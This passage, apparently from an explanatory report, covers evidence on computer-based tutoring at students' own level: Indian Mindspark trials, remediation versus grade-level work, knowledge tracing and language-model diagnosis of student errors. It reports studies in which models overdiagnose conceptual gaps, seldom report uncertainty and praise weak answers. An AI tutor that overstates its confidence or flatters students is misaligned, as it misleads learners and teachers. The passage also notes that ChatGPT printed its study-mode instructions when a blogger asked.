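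Students who spent more time on Mindspark gained more. In the second year, each ten hours of mathematics on the program was associated with a gain of about 0.07 SD, and the average student put in about 32 hours. Those hours were not randomly assigned, so part of the relationship may reflect more motivated students logging in more, although the estimate controls for each student's score the year before. In the third year, the organisers saved money by sharing each lab assistant among three or four schools. Use of the program fell by about half at first and recovered by November, but was about 15% lower over the whole year. The estimated effect for the year fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics, while the gain per ten hours stayed the same. Having an adult get students into the lab and logged in therefore seems to matter, even if that adult does no teaching.

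This is a better result than school software usually gets. Muralidharan and Singh note that replacing lessons with software has mostly failed, including in a large programme in Brazil that used Khan Academy, a free library of lessons and exercises. The programme in this trial also cost much less than the Delhi centres, at about $37 per student in the second year, compared with $180 a year.

Some of the gains may have come from Mindspark's well-made exercises, immediate feedback and ample practice, which might help at any level, rather than from matching questions to each student's level. Strong students gained as much as weak ones, but this doesn't show that the level matters little in the upper grades, where even most of the strong students were behind. Over 97% of the roughly 3.7 million mathematics questions that grade 8 students received in the second year were below grade 8 level.

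### The same program with the lower grades switched off

*Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?* (de Barros and Ganimian) reports a 2017 trial that gave every student the same program and varied only the level of the material. The 1,528 students were in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government schools in Rajasthan, and all of them used Mindspark for mathematics in their school's computer lab. Half got the normal version, which started them at the level found by a diagnostic test. For the other half, the company behind Mindspark temporarily blocked everything outside their enrolled grade. A grade 6 student in this second group who struggled with fractions could slow down and get more grade 6 material on fractions, but not the earlier number work she might be missing.

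The researchers randomly assigned students to the two groups within each class, so both groups had the same teachers, lab and classmates. Neither the students nor their teachers knew who was in which group. Both groups spent about the same time on the program but did different exercises. Grade 7 students with the normal version began, on average, with grade 4 exercises and had reached somewhere between grade 5 and grade 6 by the end, while those in the other group did grade 7 exercises throughout.

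After nine months, students who had worked at their own level scored 0.05 SD higher on a test with questions from grades 3 to 8. This difference could not be distinguished from zero, because the plausible values ranged from −0.02 to 0.13 SD.

The effect of own-level exercises varied widely between students. The table shows the effect for students grouped by their score on the researchers' first test and, separately, by how far behind the program's diagnostic test had placed them.

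| Students | Effect of own-level exercises |
|---|---|
| Weakest quarter of the grade | 0.22 SD |
| Second quarter | 0.16 SD |
| Third quarter | 0.03 SD |
| Strongest quarter | −0.12 SD |
| More than three grades behind | 0.19 SD |
| Two or three grades behind | 0.03 SD |
| At most one grade behind | −0.08 SD |

This roughly matches Pritchett and Beatty's triangle, which predicts that students far below the lesson have the most to gain from moving to their own level. But the triangle does not predict a loss for the strongest students. Their negative figures may be due to chance, or the program may have held them back with material they already half knew.

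The weakest students' share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on questions that were new in the final test and by 3 points on questions they had seen before. Of the exercises that students attempted, 95% were about numbers, and the improvement in the bottom quarter was clearest in number questions and in problems that ask students to apply what they know.

The gain of 0.22 SD in the weakest quarter of students is uncertain because De Barros and Ganimian planned 16 tests of whether the effect differed between kinds of students. If none of those differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, a gain this large in the weakest quarter would come up by chance about 8% of the time, which misses the threshold. An analysis that used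 each student's exact rank instead of quarters put the gain at the very bottom at 0.28 SD, which met the threshold. The result for students more than three grades behind, which is the most relevant to curriculum mismatch, was far from meeting it.

Only 1,078 of the 1,528 students also took the final test, with 31% missing among those who worked at their own level and 28% among the others. The rates are close, but different kinds of students might have been missing from each group. To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed the best scorers from the group with fewer losses until both groups had lost the same share, then repeated the calculation removing the worst scorers instead. The average effect was between 0.02 and 0.10 SD, so the average gain probably would not have been large even if every student had taken the test.

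The kind of school matters more. These were "model" schools, which the government set up in poorer areas but which admit students by entrance exam and teach in English. Their average grade 6 student was about two grades behind in mathematics, compared with 2.9 in the ordinary Rajasthan schools. De Barros and Ganimian expect a larger average effect where students are further behind and more varied. They cite an earlier program in neighbouring Gujarat that raised scores in government schools but not in a well-run network of charity schools. They know of only one comparable trial, in the Netherlands, and it provides little evidence about students several grades behind, who are far less common in rich countries.

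The median student also used the program for only 329 minutes, or about five and a half hours, in nine months. De Barros and Ganimian argue that if matching the level had produced the large gains in Delhi, they should have seen an average effect well above 0.13 SD, even allowing for the shorter use. The Rajasthan rate of 0.07 SD per ten hours suggests a smaller effect. At that rate, five and a half hours of the whole program would be worth about 0.04 SD, and matching the level is only one part of the program. The average of 0.05 SD is consistent with that rate. De Barros and Ganimian did find effects close to zero even in the classes that used the program most, but a student at the 75th percentile of use still spent only about eight hours on it.

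By the same reasoning, 0.22 SD for the weakest quarter is suspiciously high. It is more than five times what the Rajasthan rate would give for so few hours, and weak students in Rajasthan gained no faster than others. The true effect at this amount of use is probably positive but much smaller. The finding that students who started lower gained more is more believable than any single figure in the table, because it appears under both ways of grouping the students. Own-level work seems to help students who are far behind and to do little for those close to their grade. Someone still needs to run the same comparison in ordinary schools for 30 hours or more.

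### Why school exams showed no gain

The Rajasthan students with the labs learned much more mathematics but did no better in their school's mathematics exams. In grade 8, they scored about one point higher out of 100 on the half-year exam, with a margin of error of about five points either way. In the end-of-year exams for grades 5 and 8, the shares of students reaching each mark were, if anything, slightly lower. The results for Hindi were no better. In Delhi, lottery winners also did no better on school mathematics exams. They gained a little in Hindi, where they had been closer to grade level. The strongest third of students, whose exercises were also nearer their grade, improved on their exams.

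Muralidharan and Singh attribute this to what the exams cover. A grade 8 student who moves from a grade 4 level to nearly grade 6 has learned a great deal, but she still can't do the algebra on a grade 8 exam.

The formula that the Delhi researchers used to score their own tests shows how much an exam can miss. It gives the chance *P* that a student answers a multiple-choice question correctly:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

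Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, *a* is how sharply the question separates students just above that difficulty from those just below it, and *c* is the chance that a student with no idea guesses right. In this example, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.25, as with four answer choices, and a student's ability rises by 0.25, about the gain in mathematics in the upper grades in Rajasthan. Her chance of a right answer rises from 63% to 70% on a question that matched her level at the start, and from 27% to 29% on a question 2 units above that level. The same learning therefore adds almost eight points to her score on an exam full of the first kind of question, but only about one point on an exam full of the second. The comparison of half-year exams had a five-point margin of error, so it could not have detected a one-point gain.

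The researchers built their own tests to avoid this problem. On the final Delhi mathematics test for grades 8 and 9, 24 of the 35 questions were at grade 5 level or below and only two were at grade 8 level. Tests for different grades shared some questions, which the formula used to put all students on one scale. A tutor that teaches below grade level needs a test like this to detect its students' gains; a school that judged Mindspark by its own exam results would have concluded that the labs were a waste of money.

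Lenient marking or easy papers may also help explain the flat results, because students who already score high have little room to improve. The average mark on the grade 8 half-year mathematics exam was 89 out of 100, which is hard to believe of students who are on average four grades behind. In grade 5, 93% of students got a B or better in mathematics at the end of the year. But the grade 8 end-of-year exam looks stricter, with only 13% of students getting an A in mathematics, and it showed no gain either. The level of the questions therefore remains the better explanation, though perhaps not the whole one.

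The labs also took time away from the material on the exams. Teachers in these schools said that they covered the textbook faster and spent less time on revision. Exam results did not clearly fall, which could count as a success because it suggests that students lost little by missing those lessons, but this is less reassuring for a student whose future depends on the exam. Of the teachers who found Mindspark useful, 88% said that it had substantially improved learning, but only 32% said that it helped students do well in exams. Muralidharan and Singh had kept grades 9 and 10 out of the trial because students in those grades are preparing for high-stakes exams, and working on grade 5 fractions would leave them less time for the syllabus.

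## The case for keeping students on grade-level work

A student who spends an hour on grade 4 mathematics has an hour less for grade 8 mathematics, and she leaves school at the same age either way. If she starts grade 8 ready to start grade 4 work and learns about one grade a year, as the Rajasthan students did with Mindspark, she will finish grade 10 ready to start grade 7. To finish on level, she would have to cover seven grades in three years, or about 2.3 a year.

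Many American educators conclude that a student who is behind should stay on grade-level work and get help only with the missing skills each lesson requires. Exams and course credits also follow the enrolled grade, which is probably why the Rajasthan students' progress never showed up in their school marks. When researchers blocked Mindspark's lower-grade material, the average student did almost as well. Another worry is that students whose schools place them in lower-level work will stay there.

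### One course behind for the rest of school

A school district near San Francisco normally puts its weakest ninth-graders in pre-algebra, which doesn't count towards entry to California's universities. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) reports a trial in which 67 of these students, chosen at random, joined mixed Algebra I classes in 2019 instead, while another 98 took pre-algebra as usual. The full trial covered 1,039 students, most of them at or close to grade level.

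On the grade 11 state mathematics test, the weak students who had gone straight into algebra scored 0.19 SD higher than those who had taken pre-algebra. After correction for the number of comparisons, a difference this large would come up by chance about 6 or 7% of the time. The students who went straight into algebra also missed fewer days of school, and 21% of them had passed Algebra II by the end of grade 12, compared with 9% of the pre-algebra students.

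Students in the harder course failed ninth-grade mathematics more often than those in pre-algebra, and about half had to repeat Algebra I or take a bridging course the next year. The other half went on to geometry, which only one student from pre-algebra did. Those who had to repeat ended up no further behind than the students who had started in pre-algebra, so trying the harder course did them little harm.

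The gain still left these students about 0.7 SD below the state average. Although the harder course put more of them on the normal path, they were no more likely to meet the state universities' mathematics requirement, which only about one in seven students in either group met.

An AI tutor could also hold a student back by underestimating her and setting only easy questions, because her right answers would provide little evidence about whether she could do harder ones. Any tutor that teaches below grade level therefore needs a way to tell when a student is ready to move up, which both Mindspark and Pratham's instructors have.

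### Skipping remedial algebra in New York

American colleges have a similar problem. New students who fail a placement test have to take remedial courses, which cost money but carry no credit towards a degree, before they can take college-level ones. At the community colleges of the City University of New York (CUNY), 37% of students passed remedial algebra in autumn 2012, and 68% of those who went on to statistics passed it. Even if everyone who passed algebra had gone straight on to statistics, only 0.37 × 0.68, or 25%, would have completed both within two semesters. A longer sequence of courses loses more students, even if each course is useful.

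In Education Next's *Reforming Remediation*, Alexandra Logue, Mari Watanabe-Rose and Daniel Douglas describe their trial of what happens when students skip remedial algebra. In 2013 they took 907 new students at three of the colleges who would normally have taken remedial algebra and randomly assigned them to one of three courses, two of which included a weekly two-hour workshop. Twelve instructors each taught one class of each course, so differences between teachers can't explain the results.

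| Course | Passed the course | Passed a college-level quantitative course within four semesters |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 39% | 37% |
| Remedial algebra with workshop | 45% | 33% |
| College statistics with workshop | 56% | 60% |

These figures cover the 717 students who were still in their assigned course after two weeks, but the pattern was the same for all 907. The workshop can't explain the whole difference, because students who attended it alongside remedial algebra did much worse than those who attended it alongside statistics. Students with the lowest placement scores benefited from statistics as much as other students did.

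Douglas, Logue and Watanabe-Rose, in *Community College Students Assessed as Needing Mathematics Remediation*, followed the statistics group and the plain remedial group for seven years. Within three years, 26% of the statistics group had a two-year degree, compared with 18% of the remedial group. By 2020 the shares were 39% and 34%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The statistics group earned about $4,600 more that year. Skipping the remedial course seems mainly to have saved students time, which may have been valuable to them.

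It is unclear whether these students learned more mathematics, because the trial changed the subject as well as the level. Passing statistics isn't the same achievement as passing algebra, and all of the students planned to major in fields that don't require college algebra. Logue originally wanted to compare remedial algebra with college algebra, but CUNY taught too many versions of the college course, according to The Hechinger Report's *Inside the perplexing study that's inspired college to drop remedial math*. RAND Corporation researcher Lindsay Daugherty told The Hechinger Report that no other study of replacing remedial classes with supported college courses had found better graduation rates. In Daugherty's own trial in Texas, students who skipped remedial English earned more college credits in English but dropped out just as often.

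### Repairing only what the next lesson needs

In school mathematics, the argument became urgent after the pandemic closures, when teachers had to decide whether to go back over the lessons students had missed. *Accelerate, Don't Remediate*, from the American education consultancy TNTP, recommends "acceleration", which means starting with the current grade's lessons and adding help with earlier material only when a lesson requires it. Its evidence comes from Zearn, an online mathematics platform that a quarter of American elementary students use. Classes that followed this approach completed 27% more grade-level lessons than classes that went back over old material.

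However, the teachers had chosen the approach themselves, and an unsigned critique, *Teachers are being told to "accelerate" learning*, argues that they may have chosen remediation because their students were already struggling. It also objects that class averages can't show which students benefited. A larger analysis, Zearn's *Catching Up and Moving Forward*, partly meets the second objection by tracking 600,000 individual students. Struggling students completed twice as many grade-level lessons when they got acceleration as when they got remediation.

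But the number of grade-level lessons completed is a poor way to compare the two approaches, because a student who spends a month on earlier material will complete fewer of them that month, however much she learns. Zearn also reports that students struggled less under acceleration, which is harder to attribute to time spent on earlier material. Neither analysis used random assignment, though, so both are much weaker evidence than the Californian trial.

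A more useful study, TNTP's *Unlocking Algebra* (2025), examines which earlier skills matter most. It draws on three years of data from more than 2,000 algebra students on a different platform, made by New Classrooms, which divides algebra and the mathematics leading up to it into about 150 skills. Almost half of the students began Algebra I knowing only a third of the relevant skills from earlier grades.

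For each skill, the researchers looked for up to three prerequisites that best predicted whether a student would master it on a given day. Calculating an average rate of change, for example, has dozens of prerequisites going back to elementary school. The three that mattered most all came from grade 8, and one was finding a slope from two points. Students who had gaps from earlier grades succeeded at new Algebra I skills at very different rates, depending on which prerequisites they knew:

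| Prerequisites the student knew | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half, and none of the key ones | 13% |
| At least 80%, but fewer than half of the key ones | 31% |
| At least 80%, including all of the key ones | 58% |

TNTP had earlier argued, in a 2018 study quoted in the Texas Education Agency's *Just in Time Intervention in Math*, that students given grade-level work succeed at it more than half the time. The two studies measured success differently, but the newer study's 13% figure suggests that the claim doesn't hold for students with large gaps. The newer figures are only correlations, though, and students who know the key prerequisites may also be quicker or more diligent.

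The researchers then simulated a year of extra practice, with 50 attempts per student. Students who worked only on Algebra I gained 14 skills. Students who went straight through the grade where they had the most gaps gained 12. Students who always worked on the most advanced skill they were ready for, whatever its grade, gained 25.

Going back to the lower grade came last partly because of the simulation's design. Students who went back succeeded on 45% of their attempts, or about 22 of the 50, but gained only 12 skills because they already knew some of the material. A program that skipped what they knew would have done better. The approach that did best is also fairly close to what Mindspark does. TNTP's data therefore support selective remediation over either reviewing all the old material or doing only grade-level work.

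### Easier books or more help with hard ones

American reading teachers have usually given students books they can already read fairly well, so a seventh-grader who reads at a third-grade level would get third-grade books. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan attacks this practice in his 2025 book *Leveled Reading, Leveled Lives*. In *The Instructional Level Concept Revisited*, he argues that students can learn as much or more from grade-level texts, which also suit their age and intellect better. He told The Hechinger Report that giving students easier texts is like buying a child Velcro shoes instead of teaching him to tie his laces.

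Shanahan acknowledges that the studies favouring harder texts also changed how students were taught, but replies that nobody expects harder books to work without more teaching. That is a reasonable defence of his advice to teachers, but we still can't tell from those studies how much of the gain came from the books. When Shanahan first made the argument in *Rejecting Instructional Level Theory* (2011), there was little research of any kind. He has since cited findings that the schools with the greatest gains use grade-level texts, but those schools may differ in many other ways.

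AI has made it much easier to simplify a text. In *We Must Stop Using AI to ‘Level-Down’ Our Students*, Shuller (2026) describes using the AI tool Diffit with an eighth-grader who had dyslexia and ADHD. The class was reading *All Quiet on the Western Front*, and Diffit turned each chapter into a third-grade-level summary. The student showed no interest, waited for Shuller to give her the answers, and forgot the content between sessions. Shuller then returned to the novel with the student, and they reread passages, mapped the plot, and worked on vocabulary and background knowledge. The student began to join class discussions of the book.

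This example involves only one student, who also got much more teaching with the novel than with the summaries. Still, a short summary leaves out most of what an English class is supposed to study. Shuller would rather have AI find the passages that students will struggle with, divide long passages into shorter parts without rewriting them, and prepare vocabulary lists. A tutor could do all of this while the student reads the same book as her classmates.

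In *The Right Reading Level—or the Right Reading Challenge?*, Baigelman and Shanahan (2026) debate what to do about students who can't sound out the words in a text. Louise Baigelman, who founded the literacy organisation Storyshares, describes a ninth-grade class of 30 in the Bronx that is due to read *Brave New World*. About nine of the students are still learning to decode, which means turning letters into sounds, and another eleven read below a seventh-grade level. Background knowledge won't help much if a student can't decode the words. A teacher can show a picture of a farm to a child who has never seen one, but the picture won't help the child read the word "rhythms".

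Shanahan and Baigelman disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In his book, Shanahan recommends giving older students who can't decode the same phonics lessons and simple texts as beginners. Baigelman accepts that the whole class should study a demanding book, and wants students to practice with easier texts on the same subject as well.

### How far behind the students were

The California and New York trials are the best evidence for harder work, but their students were not very far behind. The table compares both trials with the one that blocked Mindspark's lower grades.

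| Trial | How far behind | Help with the harder work | How much the harder work relied on missing skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I in California | about one course, by the schools' placement rules | trained teachers with coaching and extra planning time | a good deal |
| Statistics in New York | had failed algebra but not arithmetic | two-hour weekly workshop | apparently little |
| Mindspark with lower grades blocked | about two grades on average in grade 6, more for the weakest | none beyond the program | a good deal |

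CUNY stopped placing new students in traditional remedial classes in 2022, but it still runs a separate remedial programme for students who struggle with basic arithmetic. The New York trial had excluded those students. The weakest quarter of students in the Mindspark trial, who seemed to lose most from grade-level exercises, had no teacher to help them with material above their level.

How well students do on grade-level work also depends on how much help they get. In California, the share of eighth-graders taking Algebra I rose from 16% in 1999 to 65% in 2013. Dee and Huffaker cite several studies of such pushes in American schools, which found that early algebra helped well-prepared students and harmed weaker ones. In Chicago, a second period of mathematics protected weak students from this harm. Teachers in the Californian trial had about 15 days of training and an extra free period each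 day, which cost about $3,950 per student who benefited.

That trial also suggests that losing extra help can set students back temporarily. Students just below grade level would normally have taken Algebra I with a second class for support, but those who joined the new mixed classes had to give up that support. By the end of tenth grade they were 13 percentage points less likely to have passed geometry, though they caught up a year later.

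The remedial courses in both trials also differed from the teaching that Pratham and Mindspark provide. Everyone in a remedial course studies the same material for a semester or a year, even those who need only part of it, and can't start the next course until it ends. Mindspark avoids both problems and keeps students in their own classes. The evidence on permanent low placement is therefore a good argument against separate tracks, but a much weaker one against spending some hours on earlier material.

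For a student who is missing only last year's skills, grade-level work with plenty of help is probably the better choice, especially if she would lose credits through delay. This also holds in subjects like literature, where a teacher can explain what a student needs to know as she reads. Mathematics and early reading build more strictly on earlier steps. On TNTP's list, 79 skills come from grades 5 to 8. A student who has mastered only the skills up to grade 4 and gains 25 a year, as in the best of the simulations, would need more than three years to learn them all. She could go faster with more practice and might skip some of them, but the key prerequisites from grades 7 and 8 have prerequisites of their own, so learning only what the next algebra lesson requires would still mean going back several grades.

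An AI tutor that followed the class syllabus could give such a student intensive one-to-one help with grade 8 mathematics. None of these trials tested intensive tutoring in grade-level work for students three or four grades behind, so the case for keeping them on that work rests on results from students who had much less to catch up on.

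## How a tutor finds out what a student knows

The grade 8 girl from Rajasthan and a classmate who was ill last month may give the same wrong answer to an algebra problem. The classmate needs to make up one missed lesson, but the girl needs several years of earlier mathematics, so a tutor has to find out which gap a student has. It can use the student's enrolled grade, the student's own account, a teacher's estimate, a test, or the conversation.

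### Grades, self-reports and teachers' estimates

A student's enrolled grade takes no effort to collect, and it is a fair guess at her level if she is not behind or ahead. Learn Your Way, a tool that turns study material into lessons and quizzes, adapts the content to the grade a learner selects. Google reports that the tool's users scored 11 percentage points higher on a later recall test than students who used an ordinary digital reader. For a grade 8 student who is four years behind, the enrolled grade would be of very little use in deciding where to start. She could select grade 4 instead, but only if she already knew that was her level.

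Asking the student directly gets closer to her actual knowledge. *RPKT* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with a language model, GPT-4o. The model names two to four concepts that a question depends on, and the student marks each one as known or unknown. For every unknown concept, the model lists the prerequisites and asks again, until it reaches the basics or a preset depth. In the demonstration, a question about how neural networks learn led to derivatives and then to limits. The method helps students who can't say what they are missing, because they only have to answer yes or no.

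The system is weakest when a student wrongly claims to know a concept, because it looks only beneath the concepts that the student marks as unknown. Tang and colleagues themselves cite research showing that students overestimate their understanding. A girl who remembers sitting through lessons on fractions may mark fractions as known, and the system would then not check the concepts beneath them. One short exercise for each concept marked as known would catch many of these cases. The system had not yet been tried on real learners.

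Teachers' estimates can be badly off too, even after months of watching a student. de Barros and Ganimian cite a 2022 study by Djaker and colleagues of grade 5 and 6 teachers in Maharashtra, India, in which 84% of the teachers overestimated how their students would do on an independent mathematics test. The average teacher's estimate was off by 24 percentage points, or 1.26 standard deviations of the scores within a class. *Understanding the accuracy of teachers’ perceptions about low achieving learners*, a study of around 1,800 primary teachers in rural India, found that about 40% wrongly believed the low performers in their class had basic literacy.

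A teacher who overrates the whole class by 24 points may still know who is weakest. A tutor could use her opinion to decide whom to test most carefully, but shouldn't use it to set the level. Teachers who work through one grade's textbook also get few chances to see what a student can do with material from three grades earlier.

### How the study modes choose a level

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer study modes, which make a general chatbot guide a student with questions and hints instead of just answering. All three companies promise that these modes adapt to the student in some way, but none of the pages describing them mentions a placement test.

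In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI promised lessons at the right level, "based on questions that assess skill level and memory from previous chats". Willison (2025), in a launch-day blog post titled *OpenAI*, quotes the mode's instructions, which ChatGPT had printed on request. Under these instructions, the model should ask for the student's goals or grade level if it doesn't know them, and keep this "lightweight". If the student doesn't answer, it should aim its explanations at a 10th-grade student. Willison got the same text in several ways, so it is probably genuine, though OpenAI may have changed it since.

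Under those instructions, the girl from Rajasthan would get explanations about four grades too high if she truthfully said she was in grade 8, and about six grades too high if she said nothing. OpenAI had college students in mind when it built the mode, and they can usually name the topic they are stuck on.

OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, advises students to state their level, for example "middle school", and what they already understand in their first message. Study mode may also ask what a student knows, and it can quiz her during the lesson. If the lesson is too hard, she is supposed to ask for a simpler example, but a student who is used to not following lessons may never do that.

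Google's Guided Learning "adapts explanations to your needs", according to Heymans (2025) in *Guided Learning in Gemini*. Meares (2025) writes in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* that Google instructs the model to ask about ambiguous requests, and that after explaining a concept, the model checks whether the student understood. Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* tells students to enter a question about their topic and click "Submit", with no step for stating a grade or level.

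Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025), prepared for Anthropic, reproduces the instructions that Claude supplies for a Calculus II study project. Under these instructions, the model should fit study materials to the student's "apparent knowledge level" and relate new concepts to ones that a struggling student probably already understands. The instructions include no method for finding out what that level is or which concepts the student understands.

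| Study mode | Does it ask for a grade or level? | Placement test | Level if the student says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode | yes, in the 2025 instructions | none described | 10th grade, in the 2025 instructions |
| Gemini Guided Learning | no fixed step, but it may ask about unclear requests | none described | not stated |
| Claude Learning Mode, sample project | no | none described | the named course |

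These modes check understanding during the lesson, but mostly of the current topic. A student who fails an algebra question may get a simpler explanation of algebra when her problem is with fractions. Because the modes run largely on written instructions, a teacher or a well-informed student could ask for a quiz that starts with grade 3 material, but the students who most need such a quiz are the least likely to think of it.

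### What one answer is worth

An adaptive test, such as Mindspark's diagnostic, doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. But a single answer can mislead, because students guess correctly and make careless mistakes. Knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, accounts for both.

For each skill, the tutor stores a number *L*, its belief that the student has mastered the skill, between 0 and 1. It also needs a guess rate *g*, the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly, and a slip rate *s*, the chance that a student with the skill answers wrongly. After each answer it updates *L* by Bayes' rule:

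after a wrong answer, new *L* = *L* × *s* / (*L* × *s* + (1 − *L*) × (1 − *g*))

after a right answer, new *L* = *L* × (1 − *s*) / (*L* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*) × *g*)

The denominator is the total chance of seeing that answer. A wrong answer can come from a student who has the skill but slips, or from one who lacks it and doesn't guess correctly. The numerator is the chance that the student has the skill and gives that answer.

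Suppose the question has four choices, so *g* is 0.25, and *s* is 0.10. With no information about whether the student can add fractions, a tutor starts with an estimate of 0.50 that she can. If she gets the first question wrong, the estimate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.375), or about 0.12. If the tutor instead assumes from her enrolled grade that she can probably add fractions, it might start at 0.90. The same wrong answer then lowers the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.075), or about 0.55, so she is still rated slightly more likely than not to have the skill. A second error lowers the estimate to 0.14.

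| Starting belief | After one wrong answer | After two wrong answers | After one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

The calculation is simpler in odds, the chance that she has the skill divided by the chance that she doesn't. With these rates, every wrong answer divides the odds by 7.5 and every right answer multiplies them by 3.6. A belief of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so one wrong answer lowers them to 1.2 to 1 and nearly cancels the assumption. Wrong answers count for more because a lucky guess is more likely than a slip. If the student had to write out her answer, lucky guesses would be rare and a right answer would be much stronger evidence.

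One extra question adds little work when only one skill is in doubt. The bigger problem is that the grade sets a high starting belief for every skill from earlier years, and a tutor that treats anything above 0.85 as mastered would never ask about those skills. It would keep asking grade 8 questions and could wrongly attribute the student's errors to weak grade 8 skills. A better starting belief is the share of similar students who have the skill. Based on the ASER results, the starting belief for simple division would be about 0.46 for a grade 8 student in rural India, not 0.90.

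The full method also accounts for learning between answers, which the example leaves out, by moving the belief part of the way towards 1 after each question. If a student who lacks the skill has a 10% chance of learning it from one exercise, a belief of 0.12 rises to about 0.21 before the next question. Developers estimate this rate, and the guess and slip rates, from many students' answers. If the estimates are poor, the tutor will update its belief too quickly or too slowly.

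The basic method also treats each answer as right or wrong, so it can't distinguish a student who reads decimals as whole numbers from one who misread the question. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) report in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* that more elaborate versions, trained to predict which wrong option a student will choose, often reach only about 65 to 70% accuracy. They blame the thin data, which contain little sign of whether a student was guessing, slipping or paying attention. A conversation can supply some of the missing information.

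### Diagnosis from a conversation

When a student explains her reasoning, a language model can infer from her words what she has and hasn't understood. In an ordinary chat, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the next reply. It keeps no separate record like *L* unless a developer adds one, so any judgement about the student shows up only in what it writes. To check that judgement, researchers ask the model to identify the student's difficulty and compare its answer with human tutors' answers.

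Mitton and colleagues, most of them at the education company Eedi, collected 922 conversations between students and human tutors about multiple-choice mathematics questions. The tutors had described each student's misconception, producing 546 different descriptions. In one conversation, a student answered 14 to 7². The tutor wrote that she confused squaring with doubling, while the best model's diagnosis was that she multiplied the base by the exponent. Both explanations fit, because both mistakes give 7 × 2 = 14, and nothing else in the short conversation shows which one she made. Asking her for 7³ might have shown this, because a student who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21.

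Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the researchers gave it the whole list of 546 misconceptions and asked for the ten most likely. Simple keyword matching put the right one first more often. Splitting the task into three steps worked better. A language model first described the probable misconception in its own words, a search program found the most similar descriptions on the list, and a language model ranked them. With this method and some training on the tutors' labels, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did best overall, even though the test used only misconceptions that had not appeared in its training. Models seem able to learn diagnosis from suitable examples, even if they don't do it well on their own.

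A tutor also has to recognise when it can't tell what went wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, using transcripts from Third Space Learning, a company that tutors school students in Britain and the United States. For each of 100 student errors, a model had to choose one of five causes or say that there was too little information to diagnose it. The causes included a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (the right method with a mistake in carrying it out). The models had detailed definitions and 17 worked examples.

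Two researchers labelled the same 100 errors separately, then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers. They judged that 21 of the errors could not be diagnosed, while each model labelled only 9 or 10 that way. The models labelled 35% of those 21 cases as conceptual gaps. In one case, a student correctly said that 6 divided by 2 is 3, but the recording became unclear during the next step, and all three models labelled the error a conceptual gap.

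They also called 61% of the slips conceptual gaps, although there were only six slips in the sample. The researchers had deliberately chosen many errors that were hard to tell apart, so these percentages don't show how often a tutor would go wrong in ordinary use. But whatever the true cause of an error, the most common wrong diagnosis was a conceptual gap. A tutor that made this mistake often would reteach ideas that students already understood, and it could place a careless student too low. One of the teachers and tutors the researchers interviewed worried that students corrected in this way for slips would decide they were bad at mathematics.

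Models that aren't asked for a diagnosis can make the opposite error and point out too few misconceptions. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments by university instructors and three models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 15% of their comments, and in 31.5% of those on the weakest answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in about 5 to 7% of theirs, even on the weakest answers. The models mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements. About half of their comments on the weakest answers included praise, compared with 23% of the instructors' comments.

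Some of this difference may come from the method. Zhao and colleagues identified misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", and the models' comments were less than half as long as the instructors'. The subject and students also differ greatly from those in school mathematics. Still, the two studies suggest that a model's diagnosis depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. Models tend to find a conceptual gap when they have to pick a cause, but may not look for a cause when they only have to comment.

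### Why agreement between models proves little

Cohn and colleagues tested whether a developer who doubts one model's diagnosis can ask two others and trust the result if all three agree. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Comparison | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before they discussed the cases | 0.59 |
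| GPT-5.6 Terra and the researchers' final labels | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the final labels | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the final labels | 0.60 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the final labels | 0.57 |
| Any two of the models | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the researchers, and a majority vote did not help. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a stronger model, scored 0.59 at its maximum reasoning effort, about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

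Agreement is good evidence only if the raters tend to make different mistakes. Suppose half the students in a group have a conceptual gap, and three models each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a student has one. If their mistakes are independent, then whenever all three agree they are right with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. The real models are between these extremes, and since they tend to err in the same direction, their agreement adds much less than it seems to. The same limit applies to repeated answers from one model, and each model's label in this study was already a majority of three attempts.

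Some of the researchers' labels may also be wrong. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 errors, and they had only the transcript, without the student's written work or the screen she shared with her tutor. The models may have been right in some of the disputed cases.

A better way to check a diagnosis is to see whether it predicts the student's next answers. If the diagnosis is that she multiplies the base by the exponent, she should answer 21 to 7³ and 20 to 5⁴. If she gives other answers, the diagnosis was wrong, however many models or people agreed with it. A live tutor can run this check during a lesson, but the models in these studies could not, because they had only a finished transcript. However, a tutor will only ask the extra question if it treats its diagnosis as uncertain, and the models in the October test tended not to report uncertainty.

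### Judging what students find hard

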